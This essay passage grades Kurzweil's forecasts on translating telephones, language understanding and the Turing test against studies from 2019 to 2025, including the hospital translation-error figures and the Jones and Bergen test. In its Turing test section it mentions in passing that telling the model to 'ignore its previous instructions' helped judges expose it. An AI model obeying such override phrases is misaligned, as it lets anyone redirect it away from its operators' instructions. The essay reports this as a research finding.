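Dedicated translation devices remained a niche product. Communications of the ACM's *Across the Language Barrier* reports that Pocketalk, a $230 handheld translator for 74 languages, had sold more than 600,000 units and held nearly the whole market. It needed an internet connection, which travellers often lack. Google's Pixel earbuds worked with a phone, and the start-up Waverly Labs sold an earpiece called the Pilot. Both people in a conversation had to wear one, and the company's founder admitted that people were reluctant to share an earphone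 with a stranger.

Kohn summed up the reviews of these products as "not bad, actually". People often used Google's conversation feature for simple public exchanges, though Google's product director said that "I love you" and "You have beautiful eyes" were popular too. These uses are undemanding because the sentences are short and predictable, and the speakers can usually see whether the other person has understood.

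Waibel was less satisfied. Speaking to Kohn on a scratchy line from a noisy railway station in Kyoto, he pointed out that a device that recognises speech in a meeting room will struggle with noise like that. He also wanted translation to be simultaneous, so that people wouldn't have to pause after every few remarks. His university in Karlsruhe already subtitled German lectures continuously in English, but lecturers speak clearly, without background chatter, and say much the same thing every year. In Communications of the ACM's *Lost in Translation?*, Waibel stressed that human interpreters can also convey politeness, sarcasm and anger. According to the same article, business and diplomatic interpreting needed more precision than the technology of 2019 offered.

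### Translation in a hospital

The effects of translation errors are easier to see in medicine. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran Google Translate on all 647 sentences from 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written for patients leaving an emergency department. Bilingual translators then turned the results back into English, and clinicians judged their accuracy and potential for harm.

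| Sentences | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 594 (92%) | 522 (81%) |
| Inaccurate | 53 (8%) | 125 (19%) |
| Inaccurate and potentially harmful | 15 (2%) | 50 (8%) |

One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning the patient should stop taking it until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In Spanish this became an instruction to keep the medicine, and in Chinese it became an instruction to keep taking it. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. Many other errors came from doctors' typing mistakes that an English reader would barely notice, such as "stain" for "strain".

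The figures of 2% and 8% are shares of all sentences, but the South China Morning Post reported them as shares of the errors, which makes the software look much safer than it was. The potentially harmful share of errors was 28% for Spanish and 40% for Chinese. Each patient also receives more than one sentence. The 100 sets of instructions contained 50 potentially harmful Chinese sentences, an average of one for every two patients, although some sets probably contained several.

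Khoong and colleagues' results were still much better than those of an earlier study they cite, in which Google's Spanish translations of patient leaflets were only 60% accurate. They deliberately included many medication changes and didn't test human translators for comparison. But they used written text, so the software never had to recognise a frightened patient's speech in a noisy ward.

A generous grader could mark the forecast for 2019 true for ordering dinner or checking into a hotel, but it is hard to call the technology "high-quality" beyond such tasks.

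### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil had already argued about the word "common" when he reviewed his forecast for 2009. He rated the translating telephone "essentially correct", or only a little late. He cited a laptop speech translator that IBM supplied to the American military in 2006, but his favourite example was Jibbigo, an iPhone app from Waibel's company. Jibbigo had a vocabulary of more than 40,000 words and translated between Spanish and English from October 2009, which was an achievement on the phones of the time.

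As evidence that people commonly used such technology, Kurzweil wrote that Jibbigo had become the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. But the Japanese version came out in 2010, after the forecast's target date, and a few days at the top of a chart are weak evidence of how many people kept using it. Jibbigo was also designed for people in the same place, whereas Kurzweil had described a phone call between friends.

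The book also forecast that hearing people would commonly use "listening machines", devices originally for deaf people, to translate speech in real time. In the review, Kurzweil graded this forecast even more generously, marking it fully "correct". He explained that it meant a translating telephone and again cited Jibbigo.

Asked in a 2011 interview whether speech translation had become common, Kurzweil replied that "it all depends on the level of quality you're looking for", according to HuffPost's *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*. He added, "I wouldn't say it's quite common yet", which is hard to reconcile with the marks he had given himself. He thought the technology was good enough for small talk or business discussions, and expected machines to reach human levels of translation by 2029.

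Kurzweil ends the chapters of his book with conversations with a fictional reader named Molly, who complains in 2009 that the translating phones keep failing. This makes his 2009 forecast easier to defend on quality, since he promised high quality only for 2019, but not on his claim that the phones would be "commonly used". The economist Arnold Kling thought translating telephones were only beginning to emerge in 2017. In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, he suggested that the software might already be effective but that people found earbuds and microphones uncomfortable.

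### Translating speech directly

Using fewer steps is one way to stop errors from spreading along the chain. Weiss, Chorowski and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to translate Spanish speech directly into English text, in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech*. On recorded telephone conversations, it scored 1.8 points higher than a chain of separate recognition and translation programs on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation's wording matches human versions.

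Google's Translatotron later translated speech without first converting it to text. In *Direct speech-to-speech translation with a sequence-to-sequence model*, Jia, Weiss and colleagues (2019) trained it to convert a spectrogram of Spanish speech into a spectrogram of English speech. A spectrogram shows the strength of each frequency over time. They compared Translatotron with a chain of only two programs, one that translated speech into text and one that read the text aloud. To measure BLEU, they transcribed the English speech with a speech recogniser.

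| Test | Translatotron | Two-program chain |
|---|---|---|
| People reading out conversational sentences | 42.7 | 48.7 |
| Telephone conversations | 31.1 | 41.4 |

The chain scored higher on both tests, by a wider margin on the telephone conversations, which were the harder material. The scores in the two rows aren't comparable with each other because the tests used different numbers of human translations. Direct translation needs recordings of the same content in both languages, which are much scarcer than translated text. Translatotron had some advantages. It kept the name "Guillermo" where the chain turned it into "William", and it could try to imitate the speaker's voice, though listeners rated the similarity only 1.85 out of 5.

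### Live calls and earphones

Translating continuously is harder still, because the software has to decide when to start. *Direct Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation with Variational Monotonic Multihead Attention* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between quality and delay. In the German sentence "Ich habe den Vertrag gestern Abend unterschrieben" ("I signed the contract yesterday evening"), the word for "signed" comes last, but English needs it second. Software that starts early has to guess the verb. One simple method, called wait-*k*, stays *k* words behind the speaker. A small *k* keeps the delay short but forces more guesses.

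Phone makers added live translation to ordinary calls a few years later. Samsung introduced it with the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, at first in 13 languages. Google followed in August 2025 with the Pixel 10, which plays the translation in a voice resembling the caller's. Apple added call translation to the iPhone a month later, starting with English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and offered translation through some of its AirPods for in-person conversations. Skype, which had translated calls a decade earlier, closed in May 2025.

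Google Meet began translating speech between English and Spanish in May 2025, and Microsoft offered an interpreter for Teams meetings in nine languages. In December 2025 Google started testing live translation in more than 70 languages through any headphones connected to an Android phone. Google reported a delay of about two seconds for its newer system, which translates speech directly, compared with four or five seconds for the usual chain of speech recognition, text translation and speech synthesis. A two-second delay is short enough for a conversation, though people will still sometimes interrupt each other.

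Hospital researchers have also tested newer translation tools. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, compared Google Translate with ChatGPT-4 on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese, so Chinese had largely caught up with Spanish since 2019, but they did worse in Russian. The potential for harm was 6% or lower. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, medical translators found no harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese translations.

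These tests again used written instructions. They make it plausible that the text translation step is now good enough for most purposes, but they don't measure how often a phone transcribes a caller's words incorrectly or how a two-second delay affects a difficult conversation.

The translating telephone does not fit either version of the theory that Kurzweil was right but late. Both versions move his 2009 forecast to 2019. People could translate Skype calls by then, but the major phone makers did not build translation into ordinary phone calls until about 2024. His forecast that speech translation would be available in 2019 did come true on time, because a phone app that translates one remark at a time is enough to meet it.

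## Language understanding and the Turing test

The simulated salesperson Kurzweil described for 2019 had "high-quality natural-language understanding". He set no test for this either, and "understanding" can refer to at least three abilities. One is doing what a speaker wanted, such as moving a restaurant booking only if a train is late. Another is answering questions about a text correctly, including questions whose answers the text only implies. A third is grasping what words mean as a person does.

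### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argues that a computer can't grasp meaning just by running a program. In his thought experiment, known as the Chinese Room, he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one batch to another. He knows no Chinese, but the rules are so good that people outside take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that a computer is in the same position and concludes that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking".

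Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he pointed out that he understands English although none of his neurons does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls this type of answer the systems reply, which holds that Searle looks for understanding in the man when he should look at the whole system. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules, and so become the whole system, and still not know any Chinese.

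Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 doesn't depend on whether Searle is right. A customer changing an insurance policy needs correct answers and the correct change, and Searle's room would provide both if its rules were good enough.

### Two language models of 2019

The assistants that people owned in 2019 could act only on fixed types of request, but researchers already had much better software for language.

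Google's BERT learned by filling in gaps in text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random and hid most of them. The network learned to predict the originals from the words on both sides. In "She put the ___ in the oven", for example, the words after the gap are the useful ones. Researchers then trained BERT further on examples of a particular task, such as marking where the answer to a question begins and ends in a Wikipedia passage. On a well-known test of this task, it scored 93.2 out of 100, about two points above the estimated human score.

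GPT-2 continued a text given to it. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict each word from all the words before it, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It could write a page or more of coherent prose. Though nobody had trained it for these tasks, it could also summarise, translate and answer questions to some extent, probably because web pages contain many examples of people doing them. But even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

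Neither BERT nor GPT-2 could run a general assistant. BERT didn't write replies, and each task needed a separately trained version, so a developer still had to decide in advance what users could ask for. GPT-2 could write about anything, but it had learned to continue documents rather than follow instructions. If a user typed "Book a table for two", it could have continued with a list of other things to do before a date.

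### High scores and shortcuts

The best evidence for Kurzweil came from SuperGLUE, a set of language tests released in 2019. Its designers chose tasks that were too hard for existing systems but that most college-educated English speakers could do. By October of that year, Google's T5 model averaged 88.9, compared with 89.8 for people and 84.6 for the previous best system. In 2019, the year Kurzweil had named, machines thus appeared to answer questions about a text almost as well as people could.

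T5's developers were careful about this result in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They suspected that the scoring on two reading tasks favoured machine answers, because T5 beat people by a wide margin on both. On two other tasks, choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event and working out what a pronoun refers to, people got every question right, while T5 got about 94% to 95%.

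Other researchers asked how the models were getting their answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| "The judge was paid by the actor." | "The actor paid the judge." | Yes |
| "The actor was paid by the judge." | "The actor paid the judge." | No |

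In both rows, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. A program that checks only for shared words will therefore answer "yes" both times, though only one of those answers is correct. This shortcut usually worked in the standard training examples, where 2,158 cases supported it and 261 contradicted it.

McCoy and his co-authors then wrote a test of cases where the shortcut fails. BERT, which got about 84% on the ordinary test, got 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Random guessing would have got 50%. People got most of the new test right, with linguists averaging 97% and untrained online workers 76%.

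The 0% seems to have come more from the training examples than from any limit of BERT itself. BERT did very well on the test after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training, half of which contradicted the shortcuts. But this fix is little help to someone building an assistant, who would have to know about each shortcut before a customer ran into it.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found something similar in a test of reasoning. Each question gives a claim and a reason, then asks which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do.

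BERT's best run got 77% of these questions right, only three points below the average for untrained people. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to follow, it still got 71%. It was relying on cue words. If only one of the two statements contained "not", for example, that statement was the right answer 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a reversed copy of every question. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", for instance, the other statement is correct. With these copies included, the cue words appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's best score fell to 53%, about the same as random guessing.

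Neither experiment included T5, which was far larger than BERT and may have relied less on such shortcuts, but the experiments still make a high average score much weaker evidence of understanding. Kurzweil's forecast about requests was false in 2019. His forecast about texts is harder to grade, but a system isn't "high-quality" enough to handle someone's money if it can't reliably tell who paid whom.

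### Conversation about anything

Google's Meena came closer to the open conversation that Kurzweil had imagined, though it appeared a few weeks after 2019 ended. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Paid judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit almost any statement, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

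Specificity matters because a chatbot can seem sensible while saying very little. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, a higher score than one of the real chatbots in the study received. Meena averaged 79% across sensibleness and specificity, compared with 86% for people and about 56% for the best of the other chatbots.

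This was a big advance, but the judges knew they were talking to a chatbot, and nobody had asked them to try to make it fail. Their conversations could also be as short as 14 turns, which doesn't test whether a system remembers what someone told it days earlier.

Boris Katz, an MIT researcher whose work in the 1980s helped lay the groundwork for Siri and Alexa, thought the whole approach was wrong. In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), he said he was proud of the assistants but called them "so incredibly stupid". His example was a robot that helps someone pack. If a book won't fit in the red box "because it is too small", "it" means the box, but if the book won't fit "because it is too big", "it" means the book. The grammar is identical, so the robot has to know something about books and boxes to tell which is meant.

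Katz didn't think that machines would get this knowledge from text, because children don't learn to speak by reading an encyclopedia. He wanted researchers to draw on psychology and neuroscience, and to combine language with sight and touch. He was right about the assistants of 2019, but later models weakened his argument about text. They had no trouble with his red box example, and they learned mostly from text, and from far more of it than GPT-2 had. Children may well need to handle boxes to learn about them, but it doesn't follow that machines do.

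### The Turing test forecast

For 2019 Kurzweil had forecast many reported passes, none of them accepted by informed observers, and growing controversy.

The best-known report came in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its clumsy English and ignorance. In five-minute conversations, it convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human. The organisers took their 30% pass mark from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction about how well computers would do by 2000. Kurzweil and many researchers dismissed the result.

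The objections to Goostman were almost exactly the ones Kurzweil had predicted. In one scene of the book, Molly, his fictional reader, has just judged a Turing test in 2019. At first she can't tell the computer, Sheila, from the human contestant. After about twenty minutes she becomes suspicious because Sheila talks about being angry with her daughter and doesn't sound sympathetic enough. A few of the other judges never work out which contestant is the computer.

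Sheila is far better than anything that existed in 2019. No chatbot of the time could have kept a careful judge unsure for twenty minutes, and Goostman's critics needed only a few questions to expose it. The forecast itself was more accurate than the scene. It was right on the main point, that no computer would have passed a test that experts accepted, but a sceptic who expected no progress at all would have been right about that too. Reports of passes were hardly "prevalent", and there was little serious controversy.

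### What changed after 2019

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Users could show it a new task by typing a few examples, so one model could do many tasks that had each needed a separate version of BERT. But it still tended to continue the user's text when the user wanted an answer. To address this, OpenAI trained later models on replies that people had written or ranked. It used the same method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

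ChatGPT could explain a contract clause, rewrite the explanation for a child and answer questions about both. It also made up facts in the same confident style. Even so, it was much closer to what Kurzweil meant by high-quality understanding than any 2019 product, and it arrived about three years late. Acting on requests took longer because a model also needs access to other companies' services.

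### The Turing test of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the version of the test that Turing originally proposed. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. This is harder for the machine than a test with one conversation, because the judge can compare the machine directly with a person. The 284 participants were psychology students at a Californian university and workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They played 1,023 games that counted.

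The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score about 50%.

| System | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
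| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges in the Turing test picked GPT-4.5 as the human, over the real person, almost three times out of four. The test also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention, because ELIZA would have scored 50% if they had guessed at random.

The persona was a set of written instructions to behave like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, rarely writes more than five words and doesn't know much about the world. This is close to Goostman's trick. Jones and Bergen reply that ELIZA's abilities also came from the people who wrote it, and that developers could build the persona into the model by further training. They also point out that a superficial disguise can't fully explain the result, since the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a good answer to the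 charge of cheating, but it doesn't show how the model would do if it had to talk at length about a job or a marriage.

The judges' behaviour is a more serious problem. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most effective methods were to say something bizarre or to order the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few judges tried them. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude and they expected an AI to be polite. The typical game contained just eight messages, so Molly, who needed twenty minutes to catch Sheila, would have had to guess.

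A stricter test gave the opposite result. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the language model for the human. They consider it premature to claim that such models have passed the test. But they tested GPT-4, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the stricter procedure may not explain the whole difference.

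Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, which runs until the end of 2029, requires a much harder test. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the three people. The conversations in Jones and Bergen's experiment lasted only five minutes, so GPT-4.5's success doesn't settle the bet, though it makes Kapor look a good deal less likely to win than he did in 2002.

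### The 2029 chapter, three years early

Kurzweil's chapter on 2029 fits the language models of 2026 better than his chapter on 2019 fitted the assistants of that year. He predicts that by 2029 computers will "have read all available human- and machine-generated literature and multimedia material" and will appear to pass forms of the Turing test that authorities consider valid, though people will still argue about it.

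The claim about reading is exaggerated, but less so than it must have seemed in 1999. Meta trained the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's experiment on more than 15 trillion words and pieces of words, thousands of times as much text as BERT was trained on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought millions of printed books and scanned them for training. But a great deal of writing remains in archives, in private files or behind paywalls, and a model can't reproduce most of the text it was trained on.

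A machine has passed what Jones and Bergen describe as the standard form of the Turing test, though other researchers dispute that the result counts. Kurzweil predicted roughly this situation for 2029, and it came four years early. If his forecasts were all ten years late, it would not have come until 2039.

In the same chapter, Kurzweil also predicted that machines would claim to be conscious and that most people would believe them. This has not happened as of 2026. A model's statements about its own experience depend heavily on its training and instructions, and even a perfect score on the Turing test would not have convinced Searle that a machine was conscious.

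### Did it happen the way Kurzweil expected?

Kurzweil expected language ability to come from neural networks running on much cheaper computers, and this part of his account holds up well. The smallest version of T5 scored 63.3 on SuperGLUE, and the largest, which had more than 180 times as many weights, scored 88.9. T5's developers also got better results from a model of fixed size by improving how they trained it, but they could not have afforded the largest model without the fall in the price of computing.

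Kurzweil wrongly expected engineers to copy the design of neural networks from brain scans and to wire them up by a process modelled on evolution. The networks behind modern language models draw loosely on decades-old ideas about neurons, but brain scans contributed almost nothing to them. Training sets their weights through many small corrections, each of which slightly improves the model's predictions of text.

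Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena simply to predict the next word, without first having to discover how the brain handles conversation and build that in. When they compared different versions of Meena, the ones that predicted the next word better also gave more sensible and specific replies, and the correlation was very strong.

Kurzweil predicted that computers would understand language well by 2019 and would have read everything by 2029, as if they had to understand language before they could read properly. He had the order backwards, because computers read first and got most of their understanding from what they read.
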